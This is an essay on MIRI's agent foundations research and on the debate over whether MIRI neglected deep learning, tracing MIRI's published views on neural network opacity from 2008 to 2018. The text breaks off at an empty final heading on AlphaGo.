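# Agent foundations as a deliberate bet against opaque AI

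## MIRI, agent foundations and the charge that it ignored machine learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom TIME describes as a founder of the field of AI alignment, set it up in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. For much of the 2010s, MIRI's researchers approached this problem through mathematics, trying to work out how an ideal agent would reason, make decisions and keep its goals. This programme was called agent foundations. During the same years, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the leading approach to AI.

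Critics say that MIRI neglected machine learning. Defenders say that it stayed away on purpose because it judged that nobody could align an opaque learned system and that the only tractable target was a system whose makers understood its design from the start. The dispute is partly about history and partly about what neural networks are.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative result with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. An image classifier takes in pixels and produces a score for a label such as "cat". A language model takes in fragments of text and produces a score for every possible next fragment.

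Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Programmers start with random ones, run an example through the network and measure the error *L*, the gap between the output and the output they wanted. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

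Here η sets the step size. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples, a procedure called gradient descent. The programmers write the update rule, lay out the layers and pick the data, but they do not write the method the finished network uses to tell a cat from a dog, and usually they do not know what it is.

Researchers can open the file that stores a neural network and read every weight. But a weight of 0.0173 doesn't give a reason that a reader can follow, as a line in an ordinary program like "if the account is overdrawn, refuse the payment" does. A single weight may contribute to the answers on many unrelated inputs, and its effect depends on all the others. Swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, can reorder thousands of numbers in the file without changing the network's behaviour. A large language model may have hundreds of billions of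 weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the network to find out what it will output on a given input. It is harder to explain why it gives that output, or to predict what it would do on inputs that nobody has tried.

This condition is usually called opacity, and interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such AIs are "grown rather than crafted".

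### What agent foundations studies

Researchers in agent foundations instead start by trying to work out what a good reasoner would be, before anyone builds one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, an equation by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. It exactly defines an agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it.

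Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so no complete model of it fits in her head. Her own next action is also one of the facts about the world, and this causes trouble surprisingly early. Offer her a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the standard formula for what would follow from taking it (call that action A, and the consequence B) breaks down:

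P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0 / 0

An agent that reasons by proof can choose $5 over $10. Suppose its program searches for a proof that taking the five brings more money than taking the ten, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five, and the sentence would be true. The first half would hold because the agent did get 5, and the second because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that whenever this can be proved about a sentence, the sentence itself is provable. A proof therefore exists, and if the agent searches long enough, it finds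 the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant point out that thinking longer does not fix the error.

People easily choose $10 over $5, but there is no theory of what they are doing when they consider the option they will not choose.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used computer chess to explain why they hoped puzzles like this would help make AI safe. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large for any machine to search, but they argued that without the idea of it, one could hardly justify confidence in any practical shortcut. They wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. This required an exact statement of the problem that a system should solve, which theorists could work on at once, and an explanation of why a practical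 system solves it, which had to wait until such systems existed.

MIRI used the name "highly reliable agent designs" for the part of its research aimed at a theory good enough to justify high confidence in a design. This part had four topics: how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to check, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI later described its aim more loosely as deconfusion, meaning making it possible to think about a subject without talking nonsense.

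### MIRI's course since 2000

MIRI was founded as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. His early writing already leaned towards mathematics. The scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* finds in it a shift towards stating hopes for general-purpose AI in decision-theoretic terms. But for years the institute also ran conferences, built a community of readers and taught reasoning skills.

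In 2013 MIRI took its present name, cut back its public outreach and moved its research to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", then the term for aligned AI. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for preferring mathematics to philosophy or to strategic studies of how the technology might develop. Good work of those other kinds was hard to buy because few people could do it, and MIRI had a comparative advantage in the technical theory. Mathematicians could also work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's opinions about AI. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of its going online. MIRI's *2013 in Review* put that year's public output of Friendly AI research at roughly the total for all previous years.

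The research agenda followed on 23 December 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented Soares and Fallenstein's report and six supporting papers. MIRI added the words "agent foundations" to the report's title only in 2016, to distinguish the report from a second agenda that MIRI meant to pursue in parallel. That agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), covered eight research areas in the alignment of advanced machine learning systems.

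According to MIRI's own chronology, by 2017 its leaders had grown more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come soon, and they opened a new programme that involved a lot of programming. Soares described the programme in a 2018 research update, and in December 2020 he wrote that it had "largely failed". After a period of regrouping, MIRI shifted towards policy and public communication in 2023. According to Bourgon, it did so because hope of a technical solution in time had declined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and politicians and the public had been more willing to listen than MIRI had thought they would be. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called policy and public communication the organisation's new top priority.

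MIRI now campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI is not short of money. A $3.4 million fundraiser and two further gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million roughly tripled its reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

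### The charge and the defence

The charge that MIRI neglected machine learning is nearly as old as its research agenda. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on the post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed. The commenter thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and that the agenda might need revision if it didn't involve building capable systems, or at least monitoring them.

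*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collected the objections that followed. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed in 2017 that AIXI closely resembled the kind of result MIRI wanted and did not seem to have been useful for real AI systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case no elegant theory of it exists. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, expected MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise for anyone to build on. Put bluntly, the complaint is that MIRI ignored machine learning while others learned how to make powerful AI. The 2016 agenda is an exception, but most of MIRI's effort went elsewhere.

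MIRI's defenders grant that its main work lay outside deep learning but deny that this was an oversight. Soares gave the reason in the 2018 update, writing that an advanced system built on principles like today's "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

This defence includes the historical claim that such reasons drove the choice. An organisation can have a good argument for a choice but make it for other reasons, or find the argument afterwards. The evidence includes what MIRI said in 2013 about comparative advantage and the interest of mathematicians, and anything its researchers wrote about neural networks at the time.

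The rest of the defence concerns whether the reasons were good ones, whoever held them and when. It needs four premises.

1. Deep networks are too opaque to align. People can read every weight and still cannot establish what a network is trying to do, or make it try to do something else.
2. Testing cannot replace understanding. A system may pass every test and then fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which its developers trained or tested it and those it later meets.
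3. A principled theory or design was within reach. Researchers could hope to produce, in the time available, either a system whose makers understood why it worked before they ran it, or the theory that such a system would require.
4. The results would matter to whoever builds advanced AI. The people at the frontier would be able to use the theory, and would want to.

One can accept that networks are opaque and that tests are not enough, and still think MIRI's research was a poor use of its time. Better interpretability might be the remedy. If there is no remedy yet, the sensible course is to stop building, as MIRI now recommends. That recommendation requires pessimism about current methods, but not the belief that a principled alternative was achievable.

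The last two premises are also ambiguous, because MIRI's supporters have hoped for different results from its research. Rice and Manheim distinguish these using P(x), which means that people can understand, and roughly predict, how an AI system x will act. A theory for building an agent from the ground up has to achieve ∃x P(x), meaning that people understand at least one advanced system. A theory for predicting agents in general has to achieve ∀x P(x), meaning that they understand every such system, including neural networks that somebody else has already trained. The first is much easier to achieve but helps only if developers adopt the design, while the second would apply to whatever they had built. Rice and Manheim found critics who seemed to attribute the second ambition to MIRI, but no MIRI researcher who had argued for it. Deconfusion is a more modest goal than either, since clearer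 concepts might help developers avoid or notice mistakes even without a finished theory.

### The forecast and the strategic bet

Most arguments about MIRI and deep learning confuse a forecast about which methods would produce powerful AI with a strategic bet. The bet was to seek principled designs or theory, whichever methods ended up producing powerful AI, because opaque systems seemed impossible to align.

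Two researchers in 2014 could have been proving similar theorems about ideal agents for different reasons. One might have expected neural networks to stall and powerful AI to come from a mathematical account of reasoning, so she was working on what she thought was the winning method. The other might have expected neural networks to produce powerful AI first. He worked on theory because he believed nobody would be able to align such a system, and he wanted an alternative, or at least a better set of concepts, to exist by then. Their papers might have been indistinguishable, even though GPT-4 would have shocked her and confirmed his fears.

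In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein allowed that people might design generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align them, and they gave this danger as a reason to concentrate on alignment. They held that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites beyond those of misaligned ones. They also expected the theory to help whether smarter-than-human AI took ten years or a hundred. These arguments don't commit them to a view about neural networks. Finding out whether MIRI's researchers also held such a view requires looking at what they wrote and said elsewhere.

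The forecast and the bet have to be judged on different evidence. The growing abilities of neural networks count against anyone who predicted that they would stall, but they do not settle whether those networks can be aligned, or whether tests can show that they have been. The forecast still affects the bet, though, because the bet assumes that developers would use the results. Even if the theorists are right about opacity, they could lose the bet if deep learning reaches advanced AI quickly, because they would have less time to finish and would have to persuade companies that already have a working neural network to adopt a different kind of design.

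## What MIRI wrote about neural networks, 2013 to 2018

If MIRI's researchers avoided neural networks because they thought nobody could align them, they would probably have written so at the time. Yudkowsky criticised neural networks in essays as early as 2008, but the documents most relevant to MIRI's choice of research start in 2013, when it turned to mathematics. These later documents contain two arguments that are easy to confuse.

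According to the general-theory argument, a better theory of reasoning and goals would help people make advanced AI safe whatever kind of system they built. Someone who believes this can be content for neural networks to become the main way of building advanced AI. Similarly, the theory of error-correcting codes helps engineers send messages by both radio and cable, so working on it isn't a bet against cable.

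The replacement argument is a bet against neural networks. According to this argument, because they are opaque, at least the parts of an AI that set its goals and choose its actions must be made of something else. MIRI's defenders have this argument in mind when they call its choice deliberate.

### The transparency post of August 2013

In August 2013, MIRI published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. Muehlhauser wrote that people who can inspect the inside of a system have more ways to check that it is reliable than people who can see only its inputs and outputs and have to rely on testing.

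Muehlhauser compared the transparency of three families of AI methods. Logical systems, in which programmers usually write the machine's knowledge by hand as statements with exact meanings, were typically the most transparent. Evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by random mutation and selection, tended to be opaque, and so did machine learning, though some kinds were more transparent than others. He quoted Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that it might be nearly impossible to understand why a complicated neural network made a judgement. They thought programmers could much more easily inspect a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached). Muehlhauser added that deep learning also "tends to be non-transparent".

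So MIRI had published the claim that neural networks are opaque, and that this matters for safety, more than a year before its research agenda. The claim was not original, and much of the post quotes engineers and AI researchers, one of whom complained in 1996 that people could test a neural network on many cases without ever knowing exactly how it worked. Muehlhauser called the ranking "one common view". When he announced the post on LessWrong, under the title *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, he wrote that he wanted to start a discussion about which parts of that view were wrong.

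He raised several doubts himself. A set of 200 logical rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he didn't know whether this would hold with 100,000 of each. A user can at least query the network for the probability of an event, which isn't always possible with the rules. In a footnote he acknowledged that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes, none of which matched a human concept, might be no clearer than a large neural network. He also wondered how much a system's transparency depends on the tools people use to inspect it. He quoted a warning that mathematical proofs of safety are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate what might go wrong.

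If these doubts are justified, a system's opacity depends partly on its size, and replacing neural networks with hand-written rules would not by itself have given anyone a system they understood.

Muehlhauser suggested investing heavily in transparent methods, but also in "techniques for increasing the transparency of typically opaque AI methods", which is what interpretability researchers do. His two early examples were extracting readable rules from a trained network and finding the input that most strongly activates a particular unit. His post is good evidence that MIRI was worried about opacity in 2013, but not that it had given up on neural networks.

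One reader on LessWrong asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough for Friendly AI. Muehlhauser had already conceded in the post that many of the most powerful methods were among the least transparent. He thought reliability had to come before capability, especially in general AI. That is a reason to want a transparent design, but not evidence that a powerful enough one exists.

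### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI later published a summary that all five had approved, along with a 62-page transcript. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so quotations from it may not be word for word.

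In MIRI's transcript, Muehlhauser comes close to the replacement argument within the first few minutes. He thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that anyone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different. So he expected machine learning to get there first and wanted MIRI to work on something else, just as MIRI's defenders describe. But he gave four reasons, none of them about opacity, for changing his mind that year and moving from strategy to technical research: nobody else would do the technical research, it attracted more able people, academics took more notice of it, and he expected to learn strategically useful things from it.

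Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to an AI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the people building the system would have to care about safety from the ground up. This view is hard to reconcile with the general-theory argument, at least as MIRI stated it two years later.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would put an excellent vision system into a Friendly AI if Google had built it with statistical methods rather like a neural network and nobody could say exactly what was going on inside it. Yudkowsky replied that he would be "basically happy" to, provided that the learning algorithm itself was well understood and the module supplied beliefs about the world without making decisions. He was much more nervous about opaque processes that chose policies, and most nervous about any that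 could modify the AI. He thought a safe architecture would have places where it hardly mattered how a component worked, but he doubted that anyone could take a large collection of opaque components and build a safe architecture on top of them.

This objection to neural networks is narrower than the present-day defence requires. Gradient descent is fairly well understood, even if the weights it produces are not, so an ordinary image classifier would have met Yudkowsky's conditions, taken literally, while a language model that makes plans and writes code for its own successor would not. He also accepted neural networks only at the power they had then, and said he would worry much more if someone ran the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

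Steinhardt suspected that MIRI wanted to rely on theorem-proving instead of statistics. Yudkowsky answered that logic was a bad fit for the outside world, which an AI would have to reason about probabilistically. He wanted something like proof only at the core, where the system changes itself and the chance of error would accumulate with every change. He was not proposing a return to symbolic AI, the older approach of building intelligence from hand-written rules and logical statements.

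The participants kept returning to transparency. Yudkowsky said that even if a program has recognised the last thousand cats, it can fail in ways its programmers don't foresee if they can't look inside and see why it worked. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Yudkowsky replied that, historically, AI researchers have looked for algorithms that work before trying to interpret them, and have given up and used the algorithms anyway when interpretation was hard. Steinhardt thought that understanding and performance improved together, because people have to debug what they build. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought, which Amodei called "the linchpin point".

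This shows that opacity was already central to Yudkowsky's case in 2013, five years before Soares's sentence about systems too opaque to align. But part of the same conversation is awkward for MIRI's defenders. Yudkowsky recalled a time when people had celebrated neural networks because nobody understood them, and Steinhardt pointed out that neural networks were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the old networks from the newer deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. He said researchers could look at the intermediate nodes of the newer networks and see what categories the system was forming, and that people were now happy to have theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed.

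Yudkowsky had an argument against opaque systems, but he didn't apply it to the methods that would soon dominate the field, because he thought they were becoming less opaque. MIRI's most influential thinker can hardly have been making a considered retreat from deep learning in 2013 if he believed that the opaque kind of neural network had already been superseded.

The transcript also records how MIRI picked its mathematical problems. One, the Löbian obstacle, concerns an agent that acts only on what it can prove, and so has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Steinhardt had assumed MIRI thought no one could build a safe AI without overcoming this obstacle. Yudkowsky told him a real AI might never run into it. He valued the problem because it was crisp enough for other people to work on, and he found such problems extremely difficult to produce.

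### Theory for any architecture, 2014 and 2015

Soares and Fallenstein's December 2014 agenda relies on the general-theory argument. In its introduction, which *MIRI posts its technical research agenda [link]* reproduces in part, they called for a way to construct agents that reliably learn what to value. They did not expect programmers to write out human values by hand.

Soares explained the reasoning at greater length in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 fundraising post. MIRI looked for problems that it still could not solve if the task were much easier, for example if it had a computer the size of Jupiter and a goal as simple as producing diamond. Soares expected solutions to these problems to help people design safer AI "regardless of their architecture". He compared the missing theory to probability theory, which helps people who build neural networks. They could probably have got quite far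 without it, he wrote, but they would have had no good way to check for things their systems could never learn because the systems had given them a starting probability of zero.

In a footnote to the same post, Soares gave the plainest early reason for not working on deep learning. He divided the open problems in AI into those that people knew how to solve with unlimited computing power, but not in practice, and those that nobody knew how to solve even in principle. Computer vision was in the first group, because a program could in theory try every possible hypothesis about a picture and keep those that gave the right answers. He wrote that deep learning was a powerful tool for this first group, which mattered for making AI more capable but was a lower priority for making it safe. MIRI also preferred problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way, and its research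 team had three people.

In 2015, Soares gave reasons for MIRI's deliberate choice to stay away from deep learning. He described a division of labour in which a large field was already working on neural networks, while a very small group took the problems that field was ignoring. These reasons have little to do with opacity.

Soares separately argued in the post that it is dangerous to build a powerful AI without understanding why it works, and gave the example of a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm had designed in a way nobody anticipated. He noted that AI researchers were advancing deep networks without much idea of what went on inside them. However, he wrote that other people were working on transparency tools for neural networks and on the missing theory, and that these shortcomings were "being addressed over time". He still expected any highly reliable system to need "at least some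 components built from the ground up for safety and transparency". This is a mild form of the replacement argument, because it allows neural networks in the other components.

In the comments, a critic objected that deep learning did have theoretical foundations and that its leading researchers understood them. Another reader, who stated the opacity problem better than the post did, answered that researchers understood the methods for finding a solution relatively well but not the solutions, and that only the solutions mattered for safety.

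Soares, who appears to have written the replies to the critic, imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI built its model of the world. He strongly expected that she would be able to explain the algorithm. He also gave a different answer, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", as something his critic might expect her to say. He had evidently considered that developers might reach general AI without understanding it, but he was not planning around that as the likely outcome.

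### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

A year later, part of MIRI began to plan around it. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor recalled in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that around March 2016 she had concluded that people working on AI safety should spend more time thinking about machine learning. In May MIRI (2016) announced that half its team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on the alignment of advanced machine learning for at least the next year.

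The slides for a workshop that August list the new agenda's assumptions (MIRI, 2016): future AI might be "substantially similar to present-day machine learning systems", general AI might arrive within twenty years, and studying how to build an AI that carries out particular tasks was both useful and feasible. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) names two main obstacles. Designers have to specify the right kind of objective, and the system has to avoid harmful side effects even when that objective doesn't quite match what they intended.

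Nobody certain that learned systems could not be aligned would choose this project, but someone who thought success unlikely might still want it as insurance in case general AI came soon. MIRI described its older agenda as agnostic about when advanced AI would arrive, whereas the new one was for the case in which it came soon. Yudkowsky's name on the paper shows that in 2016 he did not regard research on aligning learned systems as pointless.

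MIRI's representative also described machine learning as something its researchers could take as given. In a question-and-answer thread, the representative explained that they ask how one would achieve some outcome in principle, with unlimited computing power "or access to extremely powerful machine learning systems". On this account, the theory addresses what machine learning leaves unsolved rather than replacing it.

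When the paper came out in July, MIRI promised in *New paper* (2016) to divide its time about equally between the two agendas. In a strategy update the following month, MIRI (2016) forecast "modest progress" on the new machine learning agenda from five researchers, but expected advances in agent foundations as important as those of 2015. Taylor later stopped working on the new agenda and explained why in a personal statement, which she noted was not MIRI's official view.

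The split was less equal than MIRI had promised. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an annual review written for donors, gives an outsider's view that most of MIRI's published work had remained in agent foundations. The reviewer had considered the move towards machine learning a mistake, and so had no motive to understate it.

### From shorter timelines to "too opaque to align"

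MIRI started a new programme in 2017 because its timelines had shortened. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons for this, including that AI research was becoming visibly more exciting and better funded. But MIRI had been interested in running several programmes at once since 2015, as it recalled when it asked for donations later in 2017 (MIRI, 2017).

MIRI's new programme moved away from existing systems, although the prospect of early general AI, one of the assumptions of the 2016 agenda, might seem a reason to work on them. In November 2018 Nate Soares explained that the programme's aims included finding new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", though they found it stimulating to be near such a lively field.

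He wrote his sentence about opacity to explain why MIRI didn't try to make current systems more robust. He thought that even major progress in that work would not solve the problem. Here he finally gave opacity as the reason for choosing one kind of research over another, and he included a plan to look for a substitute.

Soares published this four years before ChatGPT, so he cannot have invented it to excuse MIRI for missing the success of large language models. He also wrote that Benya Fallenstein had begun the predecessor of the new work about three years earlier, so the search for an alternative began around 2015. He was writing after deep learning's early successes, however, and mentioned that many of his colleagues were "somewhat alarmed" by the speed of recent progress.

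Even in 2018, Soares thought it quite plausible that MIRI's research would make alignment possible without much changing the available routes to general AI. He compared this to interval arithmetic. An ordinary program asked for the square root of two returns a single number, which is slightly wrong because of rounding. Interval arithmetic returns a lower and an upper bound on the true value, and its only purpose is to keep the error from being larger than the user assumes. A theory of alignment might similarly add assurance to existing methods. In a footnote, Soares allowed that descendants of deep learning might be the easiest route both to general AI that people could align and to general AI that they couldn't. If deep learning was already close to general AI, he expected most of the value of MIRI's research to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems.

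### How far this supports a deliberate choice

MIRI's defenders are right that it did not simply overlook deep learning and that the worry about opacity is old. Its staff discussed neural networks with informed critics in 2013, gave reasons in 2015 for working on something else, and in 2016 started a programme in case general AI resembled the machine learning of the time.

It is harder to show that this worry led MIRI to agent foundations. The closest statement to that effect in these documents before 2018 is Muehlhauser's remark about the kluge, and he gave different reasons for his own decision. Soares and Fallenstein could have written the same 2014 agenda if neural networks had been perfectly transparent, because its central claim was that the theory would be useful for any kind of system. MIRI chose between problems for practical reasons, such as whether a problem was crisp enough for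 mathematicians and whether anybody else was likely to solve it. So the defence describes the programme MIRI announced in 2017 and explained in 2018 much better than it describes the earlier research for which MIRI is best known.

MIRI's researchers held different views about opaque AI. In 2013 Yudkowsky was prepared to accept opaque parts in a sound architecture. In 2015 Soares expected that the builders of general AI would understand it, and in 2016 Taylor wanted to prepare for the case in which they used something like the methods of the time. It is therefore too simple to say that MIRI judged neural networks impossible to align, although by 2018 Soares, writing with his colleagues' help, had come close to saying so.

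None of these documents contains the comparison that would settle the matter, in which someone at MIRI estimates the chances of aligning a deep network and of finding a principled alternative in time, and chooses between them. But MIRI's researchers wrote more on the subject than these documents. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists an account by Taylor of the main motivations for highly reliable agent design, and a post on why MIRI's researchers and Paul Christiano were pursuing different directions. From 2018 MIRI also kept most of its new results private by default, so the public documents are a poor guide to what its researchers were finding.

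Soares admitted in the 2018 post that he and the other senior staff had "never been particularly good at explaining what we're doing and why", so one shouldn't infer too much from what MIRI left out. If he was right, concern about opaque AI may have influenced the 2014 agenda more than its text suggests. But that would also make it hard to claim that MIRI had made the argument clearly all along.

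## What MIRI's researchers expected of deep learning

MIRI's published reasons explain why its researchers worked on something else, but not how capable they expected neural networks to become. Their expectations affect how much credit MIRI deserves for staying away, because avoiding a technology is a small sacrifice if you expect it to fail. Most of the evidence concerns Yudkowsky, who was writing about neural networks well before they succeeded.

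### The essays of 2008

Yudkowsky published "Logical or Connectionist AI?" on 17 November 2008. Connectionism is the attempt to build intelligence from networks of simple units. People who heard that he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules. He thought this was a silly choice to offer.

Yudkowsky was harsher about rule-based AI. He wrote that logic was good for getting from clear-cut observations to compact general laws, and for checking that reasoning from those laws preserves truth, but that researchers had for years misused it in programs that drew conclusions from typed-in statements like "all humans are mortal". He believed such systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. His own early proposal, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky,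 2002), took a different approach, describing a mind as many specialised, interdependent processes organised in five levels from code up to deliberation.

His account of neural networks is mostly a history. The Perceptron of 1957 was in effect a single unit that answered yes or no according to the sign of its weighted total. It could not learn "exclusive or", where the right answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, it would have to satisfy four conditions at once:

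b ≤ 0,  w₁ + b > 0,  w₂ + b > 0,  w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be greater than zero, which contradicts the last condition. More layers don't help if every unit only adds up weighted inputs, because the whole network then still computes a weighted sum. Units that do more than add can solve the problem, but at first nobody knew how to adjust the weights in the middle of such a network. Backpropagation solved this by working backwards from the output error, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to it.

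Yudkowsky put the delay between the Perceptron and backpropagation at seventeen years. Without knowing the history, he would have guessed a couple of hours, or three days at most. He concluded that even simple mathematics can take decades to find, so it was foolish to put off work on Friendly AI on the grounds that AI was thirty years away.

He granted that backpropagation worked well on a wide range of problems. He even thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a logical system, because more of the work happened on a chip, where he could inspect it, and less in the heads of the people typing in statements. This is evidence against the view that opacity put him off neural networks from the beginning.

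The marketing annoyed Yudkowsky. Enthusiasts had promoted neural networks as a revolt against logic and order, and argued that since logical AI had failed, neural networks must be the answer. He replied that ten thousand failures don't show what will work, and that neural networks had also gone thirty years without producing real AI, though he didn't think this alone proved anything. In a summary reprinted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, the moral is that logical AI and neural networks are "just two different designs out of many possible ones".

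Still, Yudkowsky was not a believer in the method. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky complained that neural networks could not learn to tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several. Yudkowsky didn't find this surprising and said he was "no fan of neurons" himself.

Three weeks later, on 7 December, he published "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", criticizing people who thought it wonderful that neural networks solved problems without anybody knowing how. According to a summary that a reader quoted in 2012, his message was that researchers will get nowhere unless they really understand what they want to build. MIRI later included the essay in its book of the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who disputed Yudkowsky's expectations about AI.

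The second essay is closer to the argument that MIRI's defenders now give, but it doesn't separate the claim that people can't make an AI safe without understanding it from the claim that they can't make it work without understanding it. The reader who quoted the summary, on the LessWrong page *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, objected only to the second claim. The reader pointed out that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand, but work", and said it was fine to have preferences about AI research but not to state them as certainties. That objection has held up much better than the essay's claim about progress.

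People on LessWrong still argue about what these essays predicted. The friendlier reading is that Yudkowsky meant only that a loose resemblance to the brain was no reason to expect neural networks to work, and that it would be bad for safety if they did. Critics answer that someone who expected them to work would hardly have written this way. Another suggestion is that he might have kept quiet about a promising but dangerous method, so his silence would prove little. The critics seem to be right about his expectations. He never wrote that neural networks could not lead to general intelligence, but he treated them as an old idea that too many people admired. When he praised a robot project that used them, it was partly because its designers knew in detail how the mechanism worked.

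### The programmer from the future

By 2015 neural networks were much harder to dismiss, and Soares had a chance to discuss them with Jacob Cannell, who expected them to prevail over other approaches. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising post of that year, Cannell argued that AI had become a field of approximations, like computer graphics. Graphics programmers think of a technique by intuition, try it, and keep it if the results look good for the computation it takes, without proving that it is the best one. Cannell expected AI safety to work in the same way. Developers would raise a population of childlike AIs, test them for benevolence, and increase their number and intelligence while keeping the safest designs.

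Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have claimed that the world was too messy for anything except special cases and rules of thumb. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent uncertain knowledge as a network of variables and replaced a whole class of improvised solutions. Soares thought AI was still missing several ideas as important as these models.

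This was the background to his prediction that a programmer from the future could explain how her general AI models the world, rather than just call it a big neural net. He imagined her describing how to set up the system and what data to feed it, then explaining to her visitor "what it looks like for the system to discover general relativity".

Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while programmers in robotics, computer vision and speech recognition went on using complicated hand-made systems for decades. Neural networks, he said, were finally replacing these systems almost everywhere. The networks were more complex than what they replaced, but training produced the complexity, so people had much simpler code to write. He listed fighter jets, most robot controllers and most Go programs among the few remaining exceptions.

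A developer of large language models today could say part of what Soares expected the programmer to say. She can describe the architecture and the training data, and report that after enough training the network appears to represent a good deal about the world. But if you asked her how it builds its picture of the world, an honest answer would be much closer to the one about a big neural net. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a trained network, but nobody can follow one from its data to a new theory of physics and explain each step.

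Soares's prediction is about a programmer who knows how to make general AI, so strictly speaking nobody can settle it until somebody has made general AI. A future theory might still let people explain a system they built blindly. But Soares made the prediction to support his belief that important ideas were missing, and developers have got very far without finding them. They have mainly followed the route that he mentioned as his critic's possible view.

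Cannell was partly wrong too. Like Soares, he expected the builders of powerful AI to understand their systems better than they do. He had told Soares that the people who train networks they don't understand "are not the people you need to worry about", because a good researcher must have a good high-level idea of what is going on. The leading AI companies employ many good researchers, and they train networks whose workings they can't explain.

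### AlphaGo and after

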